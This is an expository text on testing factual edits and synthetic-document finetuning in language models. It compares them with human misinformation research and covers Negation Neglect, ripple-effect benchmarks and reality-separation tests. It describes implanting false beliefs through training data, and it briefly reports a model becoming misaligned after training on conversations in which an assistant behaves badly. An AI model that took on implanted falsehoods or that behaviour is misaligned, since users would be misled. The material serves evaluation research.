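How many steps an edit must pass depends on its use. A company that wants its assistant to give the right name for a new chief executive may need only the direct questions and a few indirect tasks. Developers who use SDF to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods should give the most weight to the challenge, because anyone who wants the real information will keep pressing for it.

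## Checking whether related facts change with the edit

People who learn that a report was wrong often accept the correction but keep drawing conclusions from the report. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. An edited model can behave similarly. For example, it may place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, as edited, but still name the Seine as the river that runs through the tower's city.

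### The warehouse fire

*Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) describes and builds on the best-known experiment, which Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised in 1988. People read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. In an early message, a police investigator reported that a closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, but in a later one the investigator reported that the closet was empty. People then answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" Those who had read the correction still mentioned the paint and gas more often than people who had never read about them.

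Readers may have decided that the owner was careless before they reached the correction, and never revised that conclusion. Johnson and Seifert tested this with 64 students. Some read the correction right after the claim, so they had little time to conclude anything from it, and others read it several messages later. Both groups drew about the same number of conclusions from the paint and gas. So people must also use a discredited claim to reach new conclusions after reading that it is false.

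*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) then compared two kinds of correction with 81 students. One group read only that the closet had been empty. Another also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums, which pointed to arson. The table gives the average number of conclusions that fitted each cause.

| What the students read | Fitted paint and gas | Fitted arson |
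|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The denial alone made almost no difference, although 95 per cent of that group remembered it. Only 75 per cent of the group with the arson evidence remembered the denial, yet they relied much less on the paint and gas. They still mentioned these materials about as often as the uncorrected group, so the arson evidence did not remove every trace of the first explanation.

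In another of their experiments, some students read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most remembered this, but they rarely used it to explain the fire. Johnson and Seifert concluded that a discredited claim keeps its influence because it explains other things in the story, and not just because people remember it. Without the discredited claim about paint and gas, the story gives no cause for the explosions and toxic fumes. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the task format from their 1994 article, which most later experiments use and which presents 10 to 15 statements about an unfolding event.

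The replacement has to explain what the old claim explained. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) told people whether the misinformation came from deception or an honest mistake, and found no evidence that this worked better than simply calling it false. Even when a replacement does supply another cause, it usually reduces the misinformation's influence but rarely eliminates it, according to *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*.

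Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested whether the continued influence of retracted claims arises when people build their understanding of an event or when they later try to remember the correction. They had 435 people read a news report in which a journalist or a blogger made a claim and another journalist or blogger retracted it. The sources' credibility affected readers' later judgments only if readers learned who the source was before reading the statement. This supports the view that people build an account of the event as they read and then revise it incompletely, though some of the results did not fit that explanation alone.

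### How much influence remains

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people in total. On average, corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation, but the remaining effect was small (a correlation of −0.05). Corrections worked better when they were coherent, and worse when people had encountered the misinformation several times or had held it for some time.

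A later meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin (2023) reported that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful. The corrected version of their paper puts the average effect at 0.11 standard deviations, which is not statistically different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure combines the reduction in belief after a correction with the false belief that remains. Suppose that a false claim raises people's belief from 30 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and a correction brings it down to 50. The correction removed 20 points and left 20 in place. If we count the first as +20 and the second as −20, the average is zero, even though the correction removed half of the false claim's effect.

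Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, measured the effect of corrections separately from the remaining influence of the misinformation, and found averages of 0.48 and 0.39 standard deviations respectively. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in their reply to Butler's team, used a different calculation and got 0.39 for the correction. They defended the pooled figure as a measure of whether corrections outweigh misinformation, and pointed out that only 28 per cent of the experiments measured both effects. Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages, including his own, because the studies differ so much. There is good evidence that corrections partly work, but we can't apply any of these figures to a model.

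### What this predicts for a model

An edited model has no obvious counterpart to a reader's reluctance to leave a fire unexplained, but there are two other reasons to expect the same result, similar to the two possibilities that Johnson and Seifert separated. The model may have learned a consequence as a separate fact, such as which airport serves visitors to the Eiffel Tower, so editing the Tower's city might not change it. Or the model may infer the consequence from the Tower's old location, which many edits hide without erasing.

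Unlearning resembles a bare denial because it removes an answer without supplying another. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome does supply another answer, but it doesn't explain why a French company built the tower or why a park in Paris lies beside it. We should therefore expect an edit to change the target fact but leave many consequences of the old fact in place, unless it also supplies a coherent account of how the new fact fits with related ones. The finding about repeated misinformation suggests that this problem will be worse for famous subjects, which appear often in training text.

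### Questions that follow an edit outward

Most researchers use the RippleEdits benchmark to test whether related facts change with an edit. Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). It contains six kinds of question about facts within two steps of the edited subject or its object. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates some of them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, and the table extends that example to all six.

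| Kind of question | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of the new sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | The new sibling's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The new sibling |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? | The new sibling |
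| Preservation | Who are Prince's other siblings? | The same people as before |
| Relation specificity | Where was Prince born? | The same place as before |

The first four test whether the edit spreads to facts that depend on it, and the last two test whether it leaves other facts unchanged. (Some papers call preservation "forgetfulness".) Zhong and colleagues introduced a second benchmark, MQuAKE, in the same year. Its questions chain two, three or four facts, at least one of them edited. A three-fact question about the Tower would be "Who leads the government of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower's city?" According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models generally do worse as the chain gets longer.

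*SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 separate edits to well-known subjects in RippleEdits. AlphaEdit scored 100 per cent on aliases, 48 per cent on compositionality I, 21 per cent on logical generalization and zero on compositionality II. It probably scored zero because AlphaEdit, like ROME, ties the new value to the subject's key. If the edit is about Prince, the alias "Prince Rogers Nelson" is likely to produce a similar key. But a compositionality II question might refer to him only as the founder of Paisley Park Records, and nothing in that wording activates the edit at the layers where AlphaEdit made it.

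### Writing the consequences in

If the consequences of an edit don't follow by themselves, an editor can add them. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) automated this in *ChainEdit*. They searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for regularities such as "a person's nationality is usually the country of their birthplace", and used a language model to select those that hold generally. When an edit triggers one of these rules, the system queries the model for the missing fact. For example, if an edit gives Alice the same father as Carol, the system queries the model for the name of his wife and proposes her as Alice's mother. It then edits the original fact and the derived ones together.

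With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, the system used rules to work out the consequences of each edit and wrote them into the weights as further edits. This raised logical generalization from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent, but it does not show that the original edit spread. The higher score partly measures how many of the tested consequences the rules covered. The success rate of the target edit fell from 99.8 to 90.0 per cent because MEMIT performs poorly with several edits to the same subject. An improved version of MEMIT avoided most of this loss.

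Dong and colleagues also found that a benchmark question may depend on an intermediate fact that the model has wrong. Suppose a model is edited to state that someone graduated from a certain university, and is then asked which city that person studied in. If the model already placed the university in the wrong city, it will fail the question even if it combines the edit with its own knowledge perfectly. They therefore made versions of the benchmark that drop such questions, rebuild them around the model's own version of the fact, or state the correct fact in the prompt.

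### Answers that the edit already contains

Some questions are too easy because the edit contains the answer. If the edit is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", a model can answer "Which city should I visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" by repeating the word "Rome". In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found that 31.9 per cent of the questions in their RippleEdits test set had answers that appeared word for word in the edit. Among the questions that test whether an edit spreads, the share was 46 per cent (1,373 of 2,959).

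Combining the scores for questions whose answers are in the edit and questions the model must work out can make an edit look far better than it is. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, ordinary further training on each new fact. Its accuracy rose from 11.6 to 76.0 per cent on the first group and fell from 9.2 to 7.8 per cent on the second. The combined score would rise from about 10 to 39 per cent.

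PropMEND, their own method, is meant to fix this. Ordinary training uses a new sentence to compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. PropMEND passes that gradient through a second network, which alters it so that the model can also answer questions about what follows from the new fact. The second network is trained in advance on thousands of edits and their consequences. Accuracy on the harder questions reached 22.4 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for the next best editing method.

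Putting the new fact in the prompt also scored 22.4 per cent. The highest achievable score was low because many questions were about obscure people and places that the model knew nothing about. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second test around well-known places. Each edit introduced an invented person, such as one born in the United States, and the questions were about things like the currency of that person's country of birth. PropMEND scored 64.0 per cent when its training had included the same kinds of relation and the same places, but only 17.7 per cent in the hardest case, when both were new. This suggests it had mostly learned to propagate particular kinds of consequence rather than consequences in general.

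### Nearby facts that should stay the same

An edit can fail to change some related facts that it should change, and also change others that it shouldn't. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. For each edit, they collected related facts and divided them into those that should change and those that should not. If a footballer moves to a new club, for example, the player's league may have to change, but their nationality should not.

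One team made single edits to GPT-J with five methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and then tested related facts. On average, the model gave the new answer for 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed. For 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same, the unedited model was right and the edited one was wrong. The 62.5 per cent figure is much higher than the roughly 20 per cent that Dong and colleagues found for logical generalization, but the two teams asked different questions, so the difference isn't evidence of progress.

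Methods that changed more of the right facts did not always break more of the others. AlphaEdit changed more of the right facts than ROME (66.8 per cent against 60.5) but also broke more of the others (71.2 per cent against 65.9). GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to plan its edits, changed the most of the right facts (68.2 per cent) and broke the fewest of the others (54.5 per cent).

Facts that should have stayed the same broke more often when their keys resembled the edited fact's key. For facts that should have changed, moderate resemblance was associated with better results, but strong resemblance could be associated with worse ones. This fits ROME's algebra, since a shift towards "Rome" that spills over to a similar key does not help answer a question whose new answer is "the Tiber". Huang and colleagues describe these patterns as correlations because they did not vary the resemblance.

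Their own method plans the changes to a whole neighbourhood of facts together and rejects the roughly 4 per cent of edits that look too risky. It beat every other method on the RippleEdits questions, reaching 72.1 per cent on logical generalization with Llama 3 8B. But every method in that comparison received the neighbouring facts as additional edits. AlphaEdit scored about 60 per cent with them, compared with 21 per cent in *SUIT*, where it received only the target edit. Anyone comparing published scores should therefore check which facts the researchers edited. Testing whether an edit spreads to other facts requires leaving some of its consequences out of the edits.

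### Does a background story help?

SDF is the editing method most like the arson evidence in the warehouse experiment, because its universe context can explain why the Tower stands in Rome, who built it there and how the French were involved. This story may, but need not, be why SDF models also did much better than AlphaEdit models on indirect tasks.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the story, because the two methods also differed in how much text they used and how varied it was. The finding that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one description doesn't isolate it either, since the paraphrases kept the story. The documents may also state many consequences outright. If one mentions tourists crossing the Tiber to reach the Tower, a model that answers "the Tiber" may only be recalling that sentence.

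A direct test would use three sets of documents, equal in number and variety, which state the new location equally often:

- The first set places the Tower in Rome and fills the remaining space with unrelated detail.
- The second explains how people came to believe that it was in Paris.
- The third explains how the Tower came to be in Rome and how this fits with its French builder.

None of the document sets would mention the consequences being tested. If models resemble people here, the third set should produce the most correct consequences, and the second should do little better than the first. It might also help if the documents explicitly named Paris. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, corrections that reminded readers of the original claim reduced its influence more than corrections that did not.

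### Sorting the Tower's facts

Before testing an edit, the tester has to decide how it should affect other facts. A fact should change if its new value follows from the edit combined with facts the edit leaves alone. A fact should stay the same if it would be true wherever the Tower stood. The remaining facts are undetermined because the edit doesn't provide enough information to settle them.

- **Should change:** the Tower's country, the river that runs through its city, that city's main airport, the Tower's distance from London, and its place on lists of landmarks in Rome and Paris.
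- **Should stay the same:** its height, its year of completion, the company that built it, Gustave Eiffel's nationality, and the location of the Champ de Mars.
- **Undetermined:** whether the Tower has always been in Rome, who owns it, which metro station is nearest, and what now stands beside the Champ de Mars.

An edit can leave some related facts undetermined, and more careful reasoning can't settle them. Dong and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes two people siblings. The two should now have the same father, but the edit doesn't determine which of their original fathers that is. Their system records both possibilities so that a user can choose. A tester can likewise specify in the edit that the Tower moved to Rome last year. Otherwise there is no right answer, and the tester should check only that the model's answers are consistent with one another.

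Here is a made-up set of answers from an edited model. The unedited model gave the true answer to every question.

| Group | Question | Edited model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should change, answer in the edit | Which city should I visit to see the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | Right |
| | Where is La Tour Eiffel? | Rome | Right |
| | Where is the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company finished in 1889? | Paris | Wrong |
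| Should change, answer not in the edit | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | Right |
| | Which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city? | The Seine | Wrong |
| | What is the main airport of the Eiffel Tower's city? | Charles de Gaulle | Wrong |
| Should stay the same | When was the Eiffel Tower completed? | 1889 | Right |
| | How tall is it? | 330 metres | Right |
| | Whose company built it? | Gustave Eiffel's | Right |
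| | Where is the Champ de Mars? | Rome | Wrong |
| Undetermined | Has the Eiffel Tower always stood in the same city? | Yes | Not marked |
| | Which city did its builders put it up in? | Paris | Not marked |

The edited model got 6 of the 10 marked answers right, only 2 more than the unedited model would get. Separate scores for each type of question are more informative than the total. The edited model got 2 of 3 right when the edit contained the answer, 1 of 3 when it didn't, and 3 of 4 among the facts that should stay the same. Together, the two unmarked answers contradict the edit, because a tower that was built in Paris and never moved can't be in Rome. These scores mean little with so few questions, and a real test would need many more in each group.

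The tester should then check the wrong answers for other explanations. The model may never have known the related fact. If the unedited model can't name Rome's main airport, the airport question doesn't test the edit, and dropping it changes the second score to 1 of 2. The model may also be bad at combining facts. To check, the tester can put "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in the unedited model's prompt and ask the same questions. If it still answers "the Seine", the question may be too hard for the model, however good the edit is. The reasoning setting matters too, because a model that writes out "the Tower is in Rome, and the Tiber runs through Rome" can answer in two easier steps.

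The remaining errors need different remedies. Answering "Rome" for the Champ de Mars means that the edit changed a fact it should have left alone, and adding more edits could make that worse. Answering "the Seine" means that a related fact should have changed but didn't. The model may have stored it separately, or it may still be inferring it from the tower's old location in Paris. A question that few training documents are likely to have answered, such as "Which is closer to the Eiffel Tower, Florence or Lyon?", can help distinguish these explanations. The right answer after the edit is Florence. If the model reliably answers Florence, and gets other unusual questions right too, editing the leftover facts one by one may be enough. If it keeps answering Lyon, it is probably still using the old location, and no list of extra edits will cover every conclusion it could draw from that.

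## Checking whether the model remembers that a claim was labelled false

Developers sometimes want a model to be able to describe a false claim and identify it as false. They might train it on fact-checks of a hoax, notices that a journal has retracted a paper, or invented news stories, labelled as fabrications, about the Eiffel Tower moving to Rome. The model may learn the claim but not that it is false. People also sometimes remember a claim but forget the warning that came with it, though researchers disagree about how similar the two failures are.

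### How people remember where a claim came from

In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term "reality monitoring" for how people distinguish memories of things they perceived from memories of things they imagined, as when someone wonders whether they locked the door or only thought about locking it. They proposed that people judge by the qualities of the memory. A memory of a real event usually contains more sights, sounds and details of place and time, while a memory of an imagined one contains more of the thinking that produced it.

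Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended this idea in 1993 to source monitoring, which also covers telling one outside source from another, such as a newspaper from a friend. On their account, people usually work out the source while remembering rather than retrieve a label that records it, so they can remember a claim well and still be wrong about where it came from. This helps explain some cases of the misinformation effect, since people may mistake a detail they read for one they saw.

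Without episodic memory, a language model can't work out a source this way. It can only learn the warning along with the claim, or learn which kinds of text tend to be unreliable.

### What happens to warnings over time

If people can forget a claim's source but remember the claim, a warning about it should lose its effect over time. Psychologists call one form of this the sleeper effect. Someone hears a persuasive message along with a good reason to distrust it, and at first isn't persuaded. Over time, they stop connecting the reason with the message, and the message becomes more convincing. *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, a PsyPost article, describes a similar pattern in health news. Sensational headlines made readers sceptical at first, but the scepticism faded sooner than their memory of the content.

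Repetition can also make a claim more convincing, which is known as the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read statements that few of them could check from memory, such as "The capybara is the largest marsupial" (it is a rodent). Later they rate the truth of old and new statements, and they tend to rate the old ones higher. The most common explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

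*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The effect was much smaller (0.10) when people had to judge each statement's truth the first time they saw it.

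Repetition raised ratings by 0.43 standard deviations when there was no cue about whether a particular statement was true. When a cue had marked the statement as false, repetition lowered ratings by 0.18 standard deviations, so people trusted these statements less than new ones. Feedback, unreliable sources and qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that" all reduced the effect of repetition. Plain "false" labels had no reliable effect, but only five results concerned them, so this is weak evidence that they fail.

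General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference in this analysis. But Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) found in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* that such warnings made people more sceptical when they first read the statements and reduced the effect of repetition.

Most of these results come from tests given soon after reading. According to *The Trajectory of Truth*, the illusory truth effect should grow with time if it comes from forgetting sources, and shrink if it comes from ease of processing. Ye and colleagues found no steady growth. The average effect was 0.46 when the test followed immediately and 0.25 after more than a week. But these averages combine statements with and without cues, so they don't show how long a warning stays effective.

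The Institute for Public Relations describes an experiment, published by Skurnik and colleagues in 2005, in which younger adults (18 to 25) and older adults (71 to 86) read health claims, each followed by the word "true" or "false". Some claims appeared once and others three times. After 30 minutes, repetition helped both groups remember which claims were false. *Notes on Skurnik et al. (2005)* reports that after three days, repetition had the opposite effect on the older adults. They remembered 28 per cent of the false claims as true if they had seen them once, and 40 per cent if they had seen them three times. The younger adults remained more accurate.

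Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, showed people 15 political headlines, three of them made up. Some people saw a warning before each false headline, some saw it underneath, and some only after rating the headline. At first, the warning beforehand lowered ratings of false headlines that suited people's politics by 1.28 points on a five-point scale, compared with people who had not yet seen a warning. Two weeks later, people saw the headlines again without warnings, and belief had risen. On average they judged 1.36 of the three false headlines to be true. But everyone had seen a warning by then, so we can't tell how much the warnings were still helping.

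A rise in belief doesn't always mean people have forgotten a warning. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrections became weaker after a week, though they never made people rely on the misinformation more than they would have without one. People who had never read the misinformation also gave more answers that fitted it after a week. They may have forgotten the details of the story and guessed what seemed plausible.

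### Negation Neglect

Slocum and colleagues had already seen hints of a similar problem in models. They began each synthetic document with a disclaimer saying it was meant to make models believe something false. The disclaimer weakened the implanted belief only for egregiously false claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. Yet the models could understand the disclaimer, since they easily recognised it when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy.

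Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tried much stronger warnings. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document saying that the content was false and that nobody should believe it.

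For each claim, the researchers finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on that claim's documents. They then asked each copy 50 questions, including some that challenged its answers, and measured how often it treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 per cent |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4 per cent |
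| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6 per cent |
| The documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3 per cent |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version | 39.9 per cent |
| Training on documents that denied the claim within the sentence | 0 and 7 per cent (two claims) |

The warnings therefore lowered belief in the claim by less than 4 percentage points compared with the same documents without warnings. Putting another warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help much either. Mayne and colleagues call this Negation Neglect and found it in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

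The corrections named the actual winner, for example the sprinter Noah Lyles. They worked better than warnings alone, much as evidence of arson helped readers of the warehouse story stop relying on the paint and gas. But considerable belief remained, especially in the more plausible claims.

Placing the denial inside the sentence ("Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres") almost solved the problem. The 7 per cent result came from an invented person, Brennan Holloway, described in the documents as not a dentist. When asked an open question, the trained model answered that Holloway was not a dentist, but it still tended to write "dentist" when it had to fill a gap in a sentence. When the researchers stopped the model from learning to predict words about dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6 per cent. The model had probably learned an association between the name and the word more than a false belief.

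Mayne and colleagues found the same problem when they labelled claims as fiction, or as having a 3 per cent chance of being true. In a smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12.0 per cent before training to above 97 per cent with each of four kinds of qualifier. Warnings can also fail to prevent bad behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning that the model should not respond this way. It became misaligned about as often as it did without the warnings, though this did not happen with every model they tested.

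*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports a related gap between training and prompting. The training documents stated that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though the claim is false. After training, Qwen3-32B acted to a moderate extent as if the claim were true when the belief was harmless, but much less when it could harm the user. When the same information was in the prompt instead, the model didn't adopt the claim at all. This isn't clear evidence of Negation Neglect, because the result could also be explained by the model trying to behave as it expects Qwen3 to behave, which the experiment was designed to test.

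### Why the warning doesn't stick

A model might ignore the warnings because it can't store the claim as false while also learning to predict the documents. Mayne and colleagues tested this in two phases, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained a model on the documents with repeated warnings and on 150 questions whose answers didn't accept the claim. The model denied the claim and learned to predict the documents as well as a model trained without these questions.

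In the second phase, Mayne and colleagues removed the questions and continued training on the documents. The model's belief in the eruption quickly rose. The model could therefore represent the claim as false, but ordinary training moved it away from doing so. They conclude that training has an inductive bias towards treating such claims as true, meaning it favours this solution even though treating them as false fits the documents equally well. They don't know where the bias comes from.

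It might come from how the documents are written. Most of the text describes a world in which the claim is true, and the warnings are in separate sentences. Putting the denial inside the sentence leaves the model much less text that treats the claim as true to learn from. This explanation fits the results, but the documents with these denials were newly written and described the claim as a myth, so they differed from the others in more than the position of one word.

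Slocum and colleagues found another exception. Training no longer implanted the belief effectively when the documents told the model to pretend that the false information was true. So some instructions that come with a document do affect what the model learns from it. An instruction to pretend may explain why the false text is there, which a bare warning doesn't do.

Models also identify Harry Potter as fictional, although the novels treat Hogwarts as real. If every false statement in training became a belief, a model would present fiction as fact. Ordinary training data may prevent this because they contain many other texts that describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films. In an informal test, Mayne and colleagues mixed equal numbers of documents that supported a claim and documents that denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more far-fetched claims fell to about zero. Their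 main results therefore apply best to finetuning on a narrow set of documents, and it's unclear how often the same thing happens in ordinary training.

### Do people do the same?

Mayne and colleagues argue that people don't neglect warnings like this. If a document about Ed Sheeran's gold medal spent several paragraphs explaining that someone made it up, no careful reader would finish it believing that Sheeran had won. People also learn about abandoned scientific theories at school without coming to believe them. The immediate tests in Ye's analysis support this view, since people usually found statements marked as false less believable when they saw them again.

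Others reply that the problem may appear later. Someone who has barely heard of Sheeran could read the document today and remember in six months only that he had something to do with an Olympic medal. The sleeper effect and the results for older adults in Skurnik's experiment make this plausible.

Part of the disagreement comes from which tests each side compares. A person who has just read a document is most like a model with the document in its prompt, and in that case the model mostly rejected the claim too. A trained model without the document is more like a person weeks later. Compared this way, people and models look more alike, but the timing still differs. People understand the warning at first and may lose it over time. A frozen model doesn't forget anything between tests, so if it failed to learn the warning, that happened during training.

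The effect also seems larger in the model. Repetition raises people's ratings of a statement by about a third of a standard deviation, while training on documents with warnings moved a model from almost complete rejection to almost complete acceptance. These measures aren't directly comparable, and no human study in Ye's analysis had people read anything like thousands of documents about one claim.

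An experiment could settle much of this by giving people the documents that Mayne and colleagues used. One group would read them with the warnings, another without, and a third would read about something else. Half of each group would answer questions about the claim immediately and the other half a month later, because testing the same people twice would repeat the claim to them. No question would mention a warning until the end, when the researchers would ask whether people remembered one.

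People who read the warnings might reject the claim at first but believe it more than the third group does a month later. That would support the view that people forget warnings faster than content, especially if the increase came mainly from people who had forgotten the warning. If those who read the warnings still rejected the claim after a month, Negation Neglect would look like a problem specific to models. The third group is essential because people may guess that a plausible claim is true without having read it.

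Researchers could run the matching test on a model by questioning it at many points during training. If the model first learned that the claim was a fabrication and only later began to believe it, the change would look more like forgetting in people. If the model never learned the warning, or learned it but didn't connect it with the claim, the comparison with the sleeper effect would be weaker.

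### Losing track of what is real

Training on false facts may also affect how a model judges things that the documents never mention. Nutter and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this, and Sutradhar and Roger used it on Qwen3-8B. They gave the model questions such as "Is the Ondari River real or fictional?", wrote the first words of its answer ("It is"), and measured the probability that the next word would be "real" or "fictional". For each name, they calculated

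p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

and averaged it over three wordings and three system prompts. They used 24 invented names, each paired with a real thing of the same kind. The invented Ondari River, for example, was paired with the Irrawaddy. Subtracting the average p for invented things from the average for real things gives a score called reality separation, which is 1 if the model tells them apart perfectly and 0 if it can't tell them apart at all.

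The original model scored 0.938, while 25 models each trained with SDF on a single false fact averaged 0.620. The score fell almost entirely because the models became more willing to accept unfamiliar names as real. The average probability they gave to invented things being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while the average for real things hardly changed (0.946 before and 0.963 after). The models also remained good at recognising famous fictional things such as Hogwarts, with a separation of 0.925 compared with 0.992 before training.

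Prompt-conditioned SDF, in which the prompt supplies the fact, did less damage, with a separation of 0.842 on the invented names. Standard tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic showed no damage from any of the training methods, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

Some of the damage seems to depend on when the SDF takes place. Developers usually apply it to a finished chat model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead trains the false fact into the base model, the version before chat training, and then adds the resulting change in weights to the finished model. This method, which the paper calls grafting, still implanted the target beliefs but avoided 68 to 78 per cent of the drift on made-up things.

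Probes show a different kind of loss, in how clearly a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a probe on the activations of Llama 3 models to estimate whether simple statements such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games" were true. In the original 8B model, true statements received an average probability of 0.90 and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. After SDF on one of three egregious false facts, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, and training a new probe on the edited model didn't restore it.

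Two control models, trained on travel bookings and on ordinary assistant conversations, kept gaps of 0.88 and 0.89, which suggests that training on false facts reduced the gap in the other models. But training a third control on mathematics problems reduced the gap to 0.75, almost as much as the average for false facts, although the data weren't meant to teach anything false. A large change in subject matter may therefore be enough to make truth harder to read from activations. The test also used only 40 statements and fairly small models.

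Neither result shows that the edited models can no longer tell truth from falsehood in their answers. The entity test measures one word after a fixed prompt, and a probe can become less accurate while the model still answers correctly. The documents in these experiments had no warnings, so we don't know whether warnings would reduce the damage.

### Running the check

Suppose that a developer trains a model on news stories about the Eiffel Tower's move to Rome, with a warning that the stories are a hoax. The model should learn about the hoax and still place the Tower in Paris. The tester asks these questions before and after training:

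| Subject | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Which city should I fly to if I want to see the Eiffel Tower? | Paris |
| The claim's status | Have there been any false reports about where the Eiffel Tower is? | Yes, that it moved to Rome |
| An unrelated real thing | Is the Oresund Bridge real or fictional? | Real |
| An unrelated invented thing | Is the Draymoor Bridge real or fictional? | Fictional |

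The tester should first ask about the claim itself, putting each question in a new conversation and not mentioning a hoax. A question that mentions the hoax gives the model the warning it may have failed to learn. The tester should use both open questions and sentences with a gap to fill, because Brennan Holloway's case shows that the two formats can give different results.

If the model answers "Paris" and can also describe the hoax, it has learned both the claim and the warning. If it answers "Paris" but cannot describe the hoax, it may have learned very little from the documents, so the answer alone doesn't show that it learned they were false.

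If the model answers "Rome" but correctly describes the hoax when asked, it has learned the warning but doesn't use it. Mayne and colleagues saw signs of this in rough early experiments with retracted scientific papers. Some models repeated a paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but said it had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. If the model answers "Rome" and says the reports were true, it has probably not learned the warning at all. In either case, further questions can show how deeply the model holds the false belief.

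Chat models may agree that almost anything is a hoax if the question suggests it. The tester should therefore ask the same kind of question about a true claim, such as "Is the story that the Colosseum is in Rome a hoax?" Putting the training documents in the original model's prompt also helps. If that model can't recognise the hoax, the warning is unclear, and the developer should rewrite it before concluding that the training failed.

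The same check works for facts that were once true. If a model is edited to place the Tower in Rome since last year, "Paris" is now labelled "out of date". A model that can give both cities but not which came first has learned the facts without the label.

For the real and invented things, the tester can follow Sutradhar and Roger's method but should write a new list of names, since the published one may be in the model's training data. Some of the names should be of the same type as the subject of the edit, such as monuments. The real names should include obscure ones, because otherwise a model that recognises only famous names could score well by labelling every unfamiliar name fictional. The tester should report the average for real things, the average for invented things, and the difference between them. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the tester can ask each question many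 times and count the answers.

Two extra copies of the model make the results much easier to interpret. Training one on the same documents without the warnings shows how much difference the warnings made. Training the other on an equal amount of ordinary text about similar subjects shows how much any finetuning would change the scores. Small differences may be due to chance, because even the original model's separation of 0.938 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.848 to 0.995.

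If the model has learned the claim without its warning, adding more warnings of the same kind is unlikely to help. The developer can instead rewrite the documents so that each sentence denies the claim directly and gives the true version, then train a fresh copy of the model on them and ask the questions again.

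## Checking for damage to facts that should not change

Editing a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should not change what it says about the Louvre's location or the Tower's height of 330 metres. But the weights that an edit changes are shared by many facts, so the model may also get some of those wrong. Psychologists call it interference when learning one thing harms recall of another, and they have studied it mostly with lists of word pairs.

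### A second answer to the same cue

In the usual experiment, people learn a list of pairs such as "house–rent", then a second list that gives some of the same cues a new answer, such as "house–lease". Later they see "house" and try to recall "rent". *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* (2021) reports that they typically do worse on these pairs than on control pairs, whose cues never received a second answer. The control pairs are needed because people forget some words during any experiment. Researchers also count intrusions, which are answers from the wrong list, as *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* (2026) explains.

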